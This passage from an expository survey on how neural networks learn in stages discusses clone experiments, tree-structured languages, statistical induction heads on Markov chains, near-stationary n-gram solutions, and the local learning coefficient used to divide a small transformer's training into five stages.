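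Generating text from such a model is harder than from one that predicts the next token. A masked model gives the probability of each token given all the others, and these probabilities can contradict one another, in which case no distribution over whole texts agrees with all of them. Rende and colleagues therefore used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a Monte Carlo method that works by repeated small random changes:

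1. Start with a real sequence from the test set.
2. Hide one token and draw a replacement from the model's prediction.
3. Accept or reject the replacement according to a rule based on the model's score for the whole sequence.
4. Repeat for the other positions.

One sweep through a TinyStories sequence proposes 128 changes. The clones consist of 620 sequences after 20 sweeps each.

In the paper's examples, the two-layer clone contains the words "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". The four-layer clone is more grammatical, but in both, a story about a boy continues with a girl called Lily. Only the sample from an ordinary BERT-type transformer keeps the same main character. A repeated name is a pairwise regularity, so its absence suggests that the shallower clones also lack some low-order structure. However, one example of each is weak evidence.

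As a check, Rende and colleagues compared clones made with 20 and 70 sweeps. An ordinary transformer had nearly the same loss on both throughout training, so they considered 20 sweeps sufficient. They caution that the samples may contain residual correlations. If parts of the original stories survived the sampling, even the three-body clone would contain some high-order structure. Such leftovers would make the differences between the clones harder to see, so they can't easily explain the results.

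### Ordinary transformers tested on the clones

Rende and colleagues trained a four-layer BERT-type model on the real TinyStories and measured its loss on each clone. After a plateau of about 5,000 steps, the loss fell quickly, and the curves for all the clones overlapped until about step 6,000. If the model had already been using high-order interactions, it should have done better on the clones that contained them. Later the curves separated:

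| Clone made with | Highest order | Loss of the BERT-type model on the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Two factored layers | 3 | Hardly changes after about 10,000 steps |
| Four factored layers | 9 | Falls until about 30,000 steps |
| Six factored layers | 33 | Still falling at 100,000 steps |
| Ordinary BERT | No set limit | Still falling at 100,000 steps |

On WikiText-103, the curves stayed close together for about 20 passes through the data. The loss on the low-order clones stopped improving after about 60 passes, while the loss on the high-order clones kept falling.

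The sequence also appeared in a two-layer GPT-Neo model, which predicts the next token as current language models do. Its loss on the low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps, while its loss on the higher-order ones continued to fall. The model's loss decreased smoothly, without the plateaus seen in the artificial experiment. A network can therefore learn low-order statistics before high-order ones without a visible boundary between stages.

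The results extend the n-gram evidence well beyond the trigrams and 4-grams that Belrose and colleagues tested. They are less precise about individual orders, because the experiment doesn't distinguish order four from order nine, or order ten from order 33. Some of the differences could also reflect the clones' overall quality, as with the more and less realistic image clones, and the models were small. The experiment supports a progression from simpler to more complex interactions, but it doesn't show that models learn each order in a separate step.

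Factored attention limits how many tokens interact, but not how far apart they are, because Aᵢⱼ connects every position to every other. If the three-body clone reproduced all pairs well, its early saturation would show that the network later learned more than just longer-range pairs. It is uncertain whether the clone does so, because each layer has only a single table V. Setting Aᵢⱼ to zero beyond a chosen distance could limit the range as well, although the distances would add up across layers.

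### Languages built from trees

Bardone and colleagues cite these clone experiments and studies of tree-structured languages as evidence for the distributional simplicity bias. The tree studies, however, mainly control the range of interactions between tokens. Many of them use the Random Hierarchy Model, which *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced. In this model, a text starts as a single hidden symbol. A rule replaces it with a short string of symbols, further rules replace each of those, and the symbols in the last round are the visible tokens. Each symbol has m equally likely replacements, called synonyms, and no string can come from two different symbols.

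If each replacement turns one symbol into two, three rounds produce a text of eight tokens. The last token shares a parent with the token before it, a grandparent with the two before that, and only the root with the first four. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculated how strongly the last token correlates with each of the others. The correlation falls in steps as the tokens' common ancestor gets more distant, because each random choice of rule between them weakens it.

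A limited number of examples makes weak correlations impossible to distinguish from sampling noise. If v is the vocabulary size, a learner needs about

v m²ˡ⁻¹ / (1 − m/v)

examples to detect correlations between tokens whose common ancestor is l levels up. For v = 32 and m = 8, this gives about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples for the three levels. When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on datasets of different sizes, the final loss fell in steps at roughly these sizes.

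N-gram counts would require far more data, because the training set would have to include every possible text. There are 67 million possible texts with three levels and about 10¹⁵ with four. For four levels, the formula gives only 90 million examples.

The saving comes from grouping synonyms. Pairs of tokens with the same parent symbol have the same correlation with the last token, so a learner can recognise them as synonyms without knowing the rules. It can then treat each group as a single symbol and look for correlations between those symbols. Cagnetta and Wyart found signs of this in convolutional networks. Replacing part of a text with a synonym no longer changed the relevant internal activations once the training set was large enough for that level.

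This complicates the question of whether order or range grows. The network's final prediction depends jointly on many distant tokens, so it uses high-order structure, but each step towards that prediction can rely on correlations among just a few symbols. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, extended the idea to trees of varying shape, in which a learner must also work out which tokens belong together. Their algorithm finds the rules from correlations between a text's label and adjacent pairs or triples of symbols. Convolutional networks and transformers needed about as many examples as the theory for this algorithm predicts. Parley and colleagues also note that learning becomes virtually impossible in long texts if the rules are chosen to remove these low-order correlations.

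### Longer distances during training

Cagnetta and Wyart varied the amount of data rather than the length of training, but in online training the two grow together. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that a transformer trained online on the Random Hierarchy Model passes through a series of loss plateaus, one level at a time, with timings consistent with this kind of estimate.

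Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, tested the sequence more directly with a related language of 16-token texts. They made versions of this language by removing upper levels of the tree, which left only each token's own link to the root and the correlations within blocks of 1, 2, 4 or 8 tokens. For each version, they computed the exact optimal predictions with belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the tree.

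They then trained a transformer on the full language to fill in hidden tokens and compared its predictions with the optimal ones. The transformer first agreed most closely with the predictor for the smallest blocks, then with those for larger and larger blocks, and finally with the one for the full tree. Its accuracy rose in distinct steps. But larger blocks contain both more distant tokens and more tokens that can interact, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two causes the delay.

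Diffusion models learn in a similar order. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on the Random Hierarchy Model and checked which rules the generated texts followed. The models learned the rules for neighbouring tokens first and those for whole texts last. The number of examples needed grew by a factor of about m per level, compared with m² in Cagnetta and Wyart's formula. Favero and colleagues' estimate assumes that the model uses the symbols it has already discovered, which correlate more strongly with distant tokens than the raw tokens do.

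The same researchers trained a diffusion model with about 165 million parameters on OpenWebText. For about the first 70 million training tokens, they detected no correlations between tokens in the text it generated. With further training, correlations appeared over longer and longer distances. After about a billion tokens, the model put nearby words together correctly but did not yet produce coherent sentences.

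This is the most direct evidence on range in real text, because a correlation between two tokens is second order at any distance. But distant tokens are also more weakly correlated, so even if the model learned all distances at the same rate, their correlations would be the last to rise above the measurement noise.

Cagnetta and Wyart also tested their prediction about data requirements on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia, using single characters as tokens. In the Shakespeare text, the correlation between characters falls roughly as the distance to the power −1.4. A correlation half as strong takes four times as many examples to detect, so doubling the distance over which a model can use correlations should take about seven times as much text. The losses of transformers with different context lengths followed this rule.

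### When nearby tokens don't come first

The preference for short-range interactions may depend on the architecture. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) proposes that neural networks in general favour interactions among few variables, but that only some architectures, such as shallow convolutional networks and recurrent ones, also favour interactions among nearby variables. This is an intuitive argument rather than a proof.

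*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) appears to contradict the usual sequence. A transformer trained on an artificial grammar had learned the grammar's "global" categories by step 24,000 but did not finish learning the "local" ones until step 134,000. However, the local categories were subdivisions of the global ones, so the network may have learned broad distinctions before fine ones, which need not involve the distance between tokens.

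Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) provide a clearer exception in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*. They trained transformers to predict the last of four tokens in a two-level tree. In their grammars, a symbol can produce any pair of symbols, with random probabilities. A grammar is dense if many pairs have a substantial probability and sparse if only a handful do.

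On dense grammars, the transformers first learned to use the neighbouring token, which shares a parent with the last one. With a vocabulary of 48, they then plateaued, and learned to use the other two tokens only after roughly a thousand times as much training. The time to learn from the neighbour grew in proportion to the vocabulary size V, and the time to learn from the full context grew as about V³. On sparse grammars, the transformers learned to use near and distant tokens together, without a plateau, in a time that grew roughly as √V.

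Relative to the first stage, distant tokens could reduce the loss more in the sparse grammar than in the dense one, so the missing plateau doesn't mean that they had little to add. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine when a network learns a dependency. Plausibly, when a symbol has only a few likely products, even distant tokens depend strongly on each other, which gives gradient descent a strong signal from the start.

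Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derived the V and √V times for a simple model that predicts one token from another. The derivation assumes Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Plain SGD would give V² and V instead. The derivation doesn't cover the second stage, so the V³ delay for distant tokens in dense grammars still has no derivation.

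## Stepwise learning on synthetic Markov data

With natural text, it is hard to tell whether a network uses bigrams or only comes to resemble a bigram model as it improves. This is easier to test with synthetic Markov chains, because researchers know the true statistics. They can calculate the loss of the best unigram, bigram or trigram predictor and check whether the network's loss plateaus at those values during training.

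In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Ezra Edelman, Nikolaos Tsilivis and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of 100 tokens, mostly with an alphabet of two or three symbols. Each sequence came from a new Markov chain with random transition probabilities, so frequencies stored in the weights were of little use and the network had to estimate the chain's statistics from the sequence itself.

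### Pausing at the unigram loss

A network can approach this task in three ways. It can give every symbol the same probability, count how often each symbol has occurred so far (in-context unigrams), or count which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the current one (in-context bigrams). Bigram counts are close to optimal. If the current symbol has occurred N times before and symbol j followed it c times, the best estimate of the probability of j is (c + 1)/(N + k), where k is the size of the alphabet. The added 1 and k are there because all transition probabilities were equally plausible beforehand. In a two-symbol chain where A followed A three times out of four, the estimate is 4/6, or 0.67, instead of the raw frequency of 0.75.

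The networks went through all three strategies. At first they gave each symbol the same probability. The loss then fell quickly to that of the unigram strategy, barely changed for a long time, and dropped quickly again to nearly the best possible value. During the plateau, the networks' predictions were much closer to the unigram strategy than to the bigram one. At the second drop, their divergence from the bigram strategy fell, while that from the unigram strategy rose. Ten runs with different random seeds followed the same course, although the second drop came at different times.

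This is stronger evidence for a unigram phase than the curves from real language models. We would not expect a network that moved steadily towards the right bigram probabilities to pause at the unigram loss.

Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on chains in which the next symbol depends on the previous two. With three attention heads per layer, the networks passed through four phases: equal probabilities, unigrams, bigrams and trigrams. Long plateaus and sudden drops separated the phases. Networks with one head per layer never did better than the bigram strategy.

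### Counting bigrams with two attention layers

To predict the next symbol after the sequence ABAABA using bigrams, a network needs the symbols that followed the earlier As. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and stores that position's symbol alongside its own. In the second layer, the final A attends to all positions whose stored previous symbol is A. Those positions contain B, A and B, so averaging them gives B a probability of 2/3. This mechanism is called a statistical induction head because it averages over all the matches instead of copying the symbol from only one.

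The attention patterns showed the same mechanism. Both layers began by attending evenly to the whole sequence, which is enough to count unigrams. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second attended to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. One-layer transformers never did noticeably better than the unigram strategy, even with eight times as much training.

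The mechanism is hard to learn because its two layers depend on each other. Edelman and colleagues calculated that, in a simplified model, the first gradient step starts to train the second layer to match identical symbols but gives the first layer no useful signal about which position to copy from. The first layer begins to favour the previous position only after the second layer has partly learned to match.

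The calculation also predicted that, while the induction head forms, the first layer comes to favour positions an odd number of places back, although only the position one place back is useful. This pattern then appeared in real transformers. In a two-symbol chain where both symbols are equally common, symbols d places apart have correlation λᵈ, where λ is the correlation between neighbours. The signal for looking back d places depends on the average of λ × λᵈ over all chains. This average is positive when d is odd, but when d is even, chains with positive and negative λ cancel out.

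Deeper networks can compute the same statistic in several ways. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained three-layer transformers on in-context bigrams, using 12 random seeds. Three possible induction circuits competed during training, and the seed determined which one the trained network used.

### Chains without a unigram signal

Edelman and colleagues tested whether networks need to learn unigrams before bigrams, or whether the unigram phase just delays learning bigrams. They varied how useful unigram counts are for predicting the next symbol. When trained on chains where the counts are useless for this, networks learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original mix of chains.

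That comparison changed more than the unigram signal. If the two symbols repeat with probabilities a and b, the correlation between neighbours is a + b − 1. Its average square is 1/6 when a and b are independent and uniformly random, as in the original task, and 1/3 when they are equal, which makes the unigram counts useless. Neighbouring symbols are therefore more informative in the chains where a and b are equal, which could also speed up learning.

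The published version of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* has a better control. One network trained only on chains in which all symbols are equally common in the long run. Another trained on a mixture of three quarters such chains and one quarter sequences for which unigram counts are the right strategy. The paper compares the networks after they have seen equally many chains of the first kind, so both had the same opportunity to learn bigrams. The network trained on the mixture still took much longer to learn them.

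Networks can therefore learn second-order statistics without first learning first-order ones, and here learning the first-order ones seems to hinder them. In Bardone and Goldt's experiments, by contrast, a low-order signal helped the network find a high-order one. In the Markov task, the unigram solution doesn't help the first layer learn to attend to the previous symbol. In the simplified model, the first gradient step on ordinary chains favours attention to the current position, which leads to the unigram solution. This bias largely disappears when all symbols are equally common.

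### Shorter n-grams as near-stationary points

A stationary point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) proved in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* that n-gram solutions too short for the data are near-stationary points.

The gradient for a weight is the average product of the prediction error and the weight's effect on the predicted log-probabilities. If these effects depend only on the chain and the last k − 1 tokens, and the network predicts the true probabilities given those tokens, then the gradient is exactly zero. This holds even if earlier tokens would improve the prediction.

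For example, suppose the current letter is A, and the next letter is A with probability 0.9 if the letter before the current one was A and 0.5 if it was B. If both cases are equally common, a bigram model predicts 0.7, which is 0.2 too low in the first case and 0.2 too high in the second. Changing a weight slightly so that both predictions shift equally improves one as much as it worsens the other, so a change can help only if its effect depends on the earlier letter.

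Varre and colleagues then constructed a two-layer transformer in which no small change of this kind exists. The first layer needs n − 1 heads to represent an n-gram model, each copying the token from a different distance back. The second layer finds earlier places in the sequence where all the copied tokens match. Switching off the heads for the more distant tokens gives a shorter n-gram model. A head that is switched off outputs only zeros, and the second layer doesn't use its output. Turning on the head has no effect unless the second layer uses its output, and changing the second layer to use that output has no effect while the output is all zeros. Learning in the first layer of Rende and colleagues' factored network was delayed for a similar reason.

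The theorem holds in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large attention weights. In a finite sequence, the counts differ from the true probabilities, and with finite weights the attention is not perfectly selective. Both leave a small gradient, so these points are only nearly stationary. The proof also assumes that the first layer's attention depends only on position, that the second layer copies tokens in a fixed way, and that training uses the average loss over all possible sequences, without weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

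Near such a point, gradient descent takes very small steps, and the loss hardly changes. Eventually the curvature of the loss or the randomness of SGD moves the weights far enough away for the gradient to grow, and the loss drops. The theorem explains why a network that has reached a shorter n-gram solution would stay near it for a while. It doesn't prove that training reaches these solutions or predict how long the network stays near them.

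The theory also doesn't fully explain the sequence. With further assumptions, the result extends to models that use any subset of the relevant tokens, such as only the token two places back. Varre and colleagues point out that in randomly generated n-gram data, the more distant relevant tokens are as informative as the nearer ones. Under the theory, a network could therefore pause at a solution that skips the previous token.

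In their trigram experiment, however, the network learned to attend to the previous token first. At the start, both heads in its first layer attended evenly to all earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. One head then switched to the token two places back, and the loss dropped to its final level. In a separate run on 4-gram data, the plateaus matched the losses of the shorter n-gram models.

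The trigram sequences had only 32 tokens and an alphabet of five, so each symbol occurred about six times and each pair of symbols only about once. The theorem concerns infinite sequences, and Varre and colleagues say it is unclear what transformers compute at such short lengths, even after training. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* suggests a partial answer for a simplified two-layer transformer, whose attention also gives some weight to places where only part of the context matches. This smooths the estimate. With short sequences, a model in the "trigram" stage may therefore be combining statistics of several orders.

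### How the unigram plateau ends

Gibson and colleagues calculated how long the plateau lasts in a simplified transformer that goes through the same phases. Two numbers matter most during the plateau: δ, how strongly the first layer attends to the previous position, and β, how strongly the second layer attends to places where the copied symbol matches the current one. By a rough calculation, the loss improves in proportion to their product, βδ, so increasing either number would help little while the other is near zero.

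A more careful calculation shows that each also helps very slightly on its own. In a random chain with ten states, the average chance of returning to a state after two steps is about 10.8% instead of 10%. The next symbol is therefore slightly more likely than chance to match the one before the current symbol, and attending to that position helps predict it. For a sequence of length N, this makes δ grow at a rate proportional to 1/N. A similar weak correlation makes β grow at a rate proportional to (log N)/N. Both numbers grow slowly until the attention weights begin to respond sharply to them, and then the loss drops.

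To test the explanation, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last symbol of each sequence with a random one, which removes the direct push on δ. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. When the network learns only from its prediction at the end of each sequence, the theory predicts that the plateau's duration is roughly proportional to N/log N, where N is the sequence length. Doubling N from 256 to 512 should make the plateau about 1.8 times as long. This fits the theorem about near-stationary points, which become exactly stationary only for infinite sequences. Experiments with SGD confirmed this scaling, but the prediction doesn't cover more sophisticated optimisers or every way of encoding positions.

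The plateau can also end gradually if the network is trained on few enough chains. Gibson and colleagues trained networks on a fixed set of chains, a setting in which *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had studied similar phases. With more than about 94 chains, the network switched abruptly from unigram counts to bigram counts. With fewer, it memorised the chains. It first used unigram frequencies to recognise which chain had produced a sequence, then gradually came to use bigram frequencies. In both cases, the network moved from first-order to second-order statistics.

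A network can also generalise first and memorise later. When trained on between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, it first learned to count bigrams in context, then memorised the training chains and relied on those instead. Its predictions on new chains became worse, although it used second-order statistics before and after the change. So even in this simple setting, some stages of training don't correspond to learning a new order of statistics.

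### Heads that compete and then specialise

In the trigram experiment, both heads first learned to attend to the previous token, although one would have been enough. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studied how heads specialize. It used a single Markov chain in which the next token depends on the previous 12 tokens. Because the chain is fixed, a network can store its statistics in the weights and needs only one layer.

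The 12 positions formed three groups of four. In the main experiment, the nearest group had the strongest influence on the next token and the farthest had the weakest. The network had three heads, enough for one per group, but at first all three attended mainly to the strongest group. One head later moved to the second group, and eventually each head attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues also trained networks given only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full network's predictions most resembled those of the 4-token network first, then the 8-token network, then the 12-token network.

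They explain this with a simplified regression task. If the three heads start out almost identical, they receive almost identical gradients, so each learns a third of the contribution from the strongest group. Small initial differences grow until one head starts learning a different group. At first this head still attends partly to the strongest group, where its newly learned output is wrong, so the other two heads learn to cancel the error. As its attention moves to the new group, the correction fades and the other two each take over half of the strongest group's contribution. In a simplified transformer trained on the original task, the remaining heads made the same kind of correction.

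If the attention weights of all heads start at exactly zero in the simplified transformer, the heads stay identical and learn only the strongest pattern. On small datasets, networks went through fewer stages before their performance on new data peaked. With 600 training sequences, even a network that had overfitted gave little weight to the third group.

This experiment is better evidence about the range of the dependencies a network learns than about their order. Each earlier token adds to the score of the next token independently of the others, as in a single layer of factored attention. The later stages add more distant tokens, but the network doesn't have to learn any effect specific to a combination of tokens. Distance doesn't seem to cause the stages either, because the heads competed and then specialised in the same way when Yüksel and colleagues reversed the ranking of the groups.

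How clearly the stages separate depends on how much the groups differ in strength. When each group was 1.5 times as strong as the next, training had three distinct stages. At a ratio of 1.3, the stages overlapped. When all groups were equally strong, the network learned one of them first and then the other two together.

### From Markov chains to natural text

In the in-context task, a single mechanism, the induction head, improves the predictions for every pair of symbols by letting the network estimate all the transition probabilities of a new chain. Early in pretraining, by contrast, a language model mostly has to store the frequencies of individual token pairs, some of which appear millions of times and others only once.

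Even if a model learned each pair abruptly, the total loss could still fall smoothly. Suppose 10,000 pairs are worth learning, the r-th most common pair contributes a share of the possible improvement proportional to 1/r, and the model learns the pairs from most common to rarest. The first 10 pairs give 30% of the improvement, the first 100 give 53%, and the first 1,000 give 76%. After the first 100, no single pair contributes more than about 0.1%, so the individual steps are too small to see in the loss curve.

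The learning of different orders also overlaps. A model may well learn a common trigram such as "one of the" before most rare bigrams. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) summarises Chang and colleagues as finding that language models learn n-grams early and then gradually refine the rare ones. Low-order statistics of text also carry information about high-order ones, as in Bardone and Goldt's correlated data, where the plateaus disappeared.

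The phases also use statistics from different sources, though they share names. In the Markov task, a network in the unigram phase counts the symbols in its context, whereas Pythia in its early unigram phase relied on frequencies from its training corpus. The synthetic experiments therefore don't directly explain the early peaks in Pythia's resemblance to n-gram models.

They are more relevant to mechanisms that improve many predictions at once. An induction head helps wherever text repeats itself, whichever tokens are involved, so its formation can visibly change the loss even when learning individual n-grams does not.

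## Dividing training into stages by the shape of the loss landscape

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided training into stages without choosing a data statistic beforehand. At each checkpoint, they measured how sensitive the loss was to small changes in the weights. They placed stage boundaries where this measure levelled off, and then looked for what the network had learned in each stage. Looking for a bigram phase, by contrast, requires choosing bigrams as the measure beforehand, and the boundaries then depend on where the bigram curve bends.

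The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights. A point in the landscape is degenerate if many combinations of small changes to the weights leave the loss nearly the same. At other points, almost any small change raises the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures degeneracy and is lower at more degenerate points. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced it as a local version of a quantity from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weights can give the same predictions.

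### The volume of low-loss weights

Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above that of the checkpoint. This volume shrinks as ε gets smaller, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent that describes how fast. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

where c is a constant.

With a single weight, the volume is the width of an interval. If the loss is w², the weights with a loss of at most ε lie between −√ε and √ε. The width is 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4.

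| Loss | Width at ε = 0.01 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | Width shrinks by a factor of | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1/4 |

The LLC depends only on how a valley's width scales with the loss threshold, so it doesn't measure curvature. At any given threshold, the valley of 100w² is ten times as narrow as that of w², but both have the same LLC because both widths shrink as the square root of the threshold.

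When the loss is a sum of terms, one for each weight, their contributions to the LLC add up. For example, w₁² + w₂² + w₃² has an LLC of 3/2, and w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The LLC therefore resembles half the number of weights the network effectively uses, except that weights with only a slight effect on the loss count for less.

Exact values of the local learning coefficient (LLC) are known for a few tiny networks. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs the inputs from them. A solution that represents five of the inputs has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069. Representing the sixth input fixes three more weights, which raises the LLC to 8.5 and lowers the loss to 0.048.

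### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can compute this volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate the LLC by taking a random walk from the checkpoint. Each step of the walk combines a small move downhill on the loss, some random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. This method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint),

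where nβ sets how strongly the walk prefers low losses.

The one-weight examples show why this works. Without the pull, a walk on the loss w² visits each value of w with a frequency proportional to exp(−nβw²). Its average loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. On w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 walks of 200 steps from each checkpoint of their main language model. Each step of a walk takes about as much compute as a training step, so estimating the LLC throughout training took around 200 GPU-hours, compared with about six for training the model.

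*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which uses the LLC to study another kind of small model, recommends setting the strength of the pull so that the walk samples a region large enough to capture the volume around the minimum but too small to include neighbouring minima. If the pull is too weak, the walk can escape to weights with lower loss, and the estimate can become negative.

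A strong pull also distorts the estimate. The losses 10w² and 0.01w² both have an LLC of 1/2, but with the settings for the two-layer language model, a long walk would give an estimate above 0.4 for the first and below 0.01 for the second. Very shallow directions add almost nothing to the estimate. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing checkpoints than as absolute values.

The LLC is defined at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training when the pull was strong enough, but they consider it an open problem why the method works away from a minimum.

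### When a more complex solution wins

Singular learning theory is about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates all of these probabilities as data arrive, rather than following a single path through the landscape.

After n samples, the probability of a region of weights depends on two things. One is how well its best weights fit the data, which contributes a factor of exp(−nL), where L is their loss in nats (units based on the natural logarithm, each worth 1.44 bits). The other is how much volume lies close to those weights. Only weights with a loss within about 1/n of the best fit the data almost as well, and their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

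F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Learning favors the region with the lowest free energy, which is the sum of an error term and a complexity term. The error term grows in proportion to the number of training examples, n, while the complexity term grows only logarithmically. A simple solution can therefore have the lowest free energy when there is little data, and a more accurate but more complex one can replace it as n grows.

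For example, suppose solution B's loss is 0.01 lower than solution A's, but its LLC is 10 higher. B becomes preferable when 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 samples.

| Samples | B's advantage from lower loss (0.01n) | B's penalty for higher LLC (10 log n) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | A |
| 8,000 | 80 | 90 | A |
| 9,118 | 91 | 91 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 115 | B |

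The switch is abrupt because these differences are logarithms of probability ratios. At 8,000 samples, A is about 19,000 times as probable as B. At 10,000, B is about 2,700 times as probable as A. (The formula leaves out smaller terms, which could shift the crossover.)

The same trade-off gives a Bayesian learner a reason to use low-order statistics first. An n-gram model is a table of probabilities, and if none of the probabilities is zero, its LLC is half the number of entries that can vary freely. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, a unigram table has 99 free entries and a bigram table has 9,900. If bigrams lower the loss by 1 nat per token, the bigram table becomes preferable only after about 53,000 tokens.

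Hoogland and colleagues apply this result to gradient descent only by analogy. Gradient descent moves a single set of weights through the landscape, and it may be slow to reach a better solution even when there is ample data to favor that solution. For example, the near-stationary points in the Markov experiments delay learning for reasons the free-energy formula doesn't include. Singular learning theory gives a reason to measure the LLC during training, but it doesn't prove that training will have stages.

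### Placing boundaries at plateaus

In the analogy, a network stays near one solution for a while and then moves to another with a different LLC. The LLC should therefore level off between periods of change, so Hoogland and colleagues put the stage boundaries at these plateaus.

They first used a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, to fit a smooth curve to the noisy LLC estimates. They then calculated the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. A boundary is a point where the slope is zero.

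Peaks and troughs in the LLC are easy to find because the slope changes sign there. But if the LLC rises, flattens and rises again, the slope may never reach zero. In that case, a point qualifies if the slope there is below a chosen tolerance and smaller than at the points around it.

The result depends on the spacing between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether researchers measure the slope against the training step or its logarithm. Using the logarithm doesn't move any point where the slope is exactly zero, but it can change which nearly flat stretches count as plateaus. Once researchers have made these choices, the procedure finds the boundaries automatically.

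### Five stages in a small language model

The main language model was a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads in each layer and about 3.4 million weights. It trained for 50,000 steps on roughly five billion tokens from the Pile, with a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. The learning rate was constant, so changes in it can't explain the boundaries. The procedure divided training into five stages:

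| Stage | Steps | LLC | Main change observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Rises | The model learns bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rises | It learns common n-grams and starts to use token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Rises slightly | None identified |

The evidence for a bigram stage comes from a bigram score, the cross-entropy between the bigram frequencies in the corpus and the model's predictions. The model's score reached its minimum around the first boundary, only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value.

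This excess is a KL divergence of 0.43 bits, compared with 3.86 bits for a unigram model in Chang and Bergen's corpus. Their vocabulary was about six times as large, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, overlap between unigram and bigram frequencies can hardly explain so low a value, and the model's predictions were very close to those of a bigram model.

A separate test supports this. Hoogland and colleagues set the model's learned information about token positions to zero and measured the loss again. This made almost no difference until the first boundary, as we would expect from a model that needs only the current token, but increased the loss after it.

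For LM2, they compiled a list of 1,000 common n-grams of each length by splitting entries of the larger GPT-2 vocabulary into tokens from their own smaller one. Many of these n-grams are words cut into pieces, such as L/in/ux and P/y/th/on. The n-gram score is the model's average loss on ordinary text at position n, divided by its average loss on the last token of these n-grams. A rise in the score means that the model's loss fell by a larger proportion on the common n-grams than on text in general.

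The scores for three and four tokens rose sharply during LM2, so the model was learning third- and fourth-order statistics, though mostly ones that complete frequent words. Like other n-gram measures, the score doesn't separate order from range. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which builds on the same five stages, describes LM2 more broadly as the stage when the model learns "multigrams", which may have gaps between their tokens.

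In LM3, two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token. In LM4, two heads in the second layer became induction heads, completing the induction circuit. At the same time, the model's loss on the 500th token of a text fell relative to its loss on the 50th, so it was making better use of the preceding text. For example, it became better at completing the name D/urs/ley when the name had appeared once before.

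Each stage is named for its most visible change, but some changes span several stages. The previous-token heads kept developing during LM4. The heads that later formed the induction circuit started exchanging information in LM2, before the circuit was measurable in the model's attention patterns or predictions.

Nobody has identified a main change in LM5, and *Embryology of a Language Model* still lists it as undetermined. The LLC estimates are also noisy late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues say the stage may contain several shorter ones.

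The small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens may have made the plateau at step 900 more prominent, because individual bigrams are frequent. A larger vocabulary would spread the same text over many rarer bigrams, which could make the end of the bigram stage less distinct.

The same change doesn't always fall at the same numbered boundary. At step 900 in a one-layer version of the model, the bigram score reached its minimum, the model began to benefit from token positions, and its n-gram scores started to rise, exactly as in the two-layer model. But step 900 was the one-layer model's second LLC boundary, because its LLC had already peaked at around step 400 and then fallen. Hoogland and colleagues didn't investigate why.

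### A second case with linear regression

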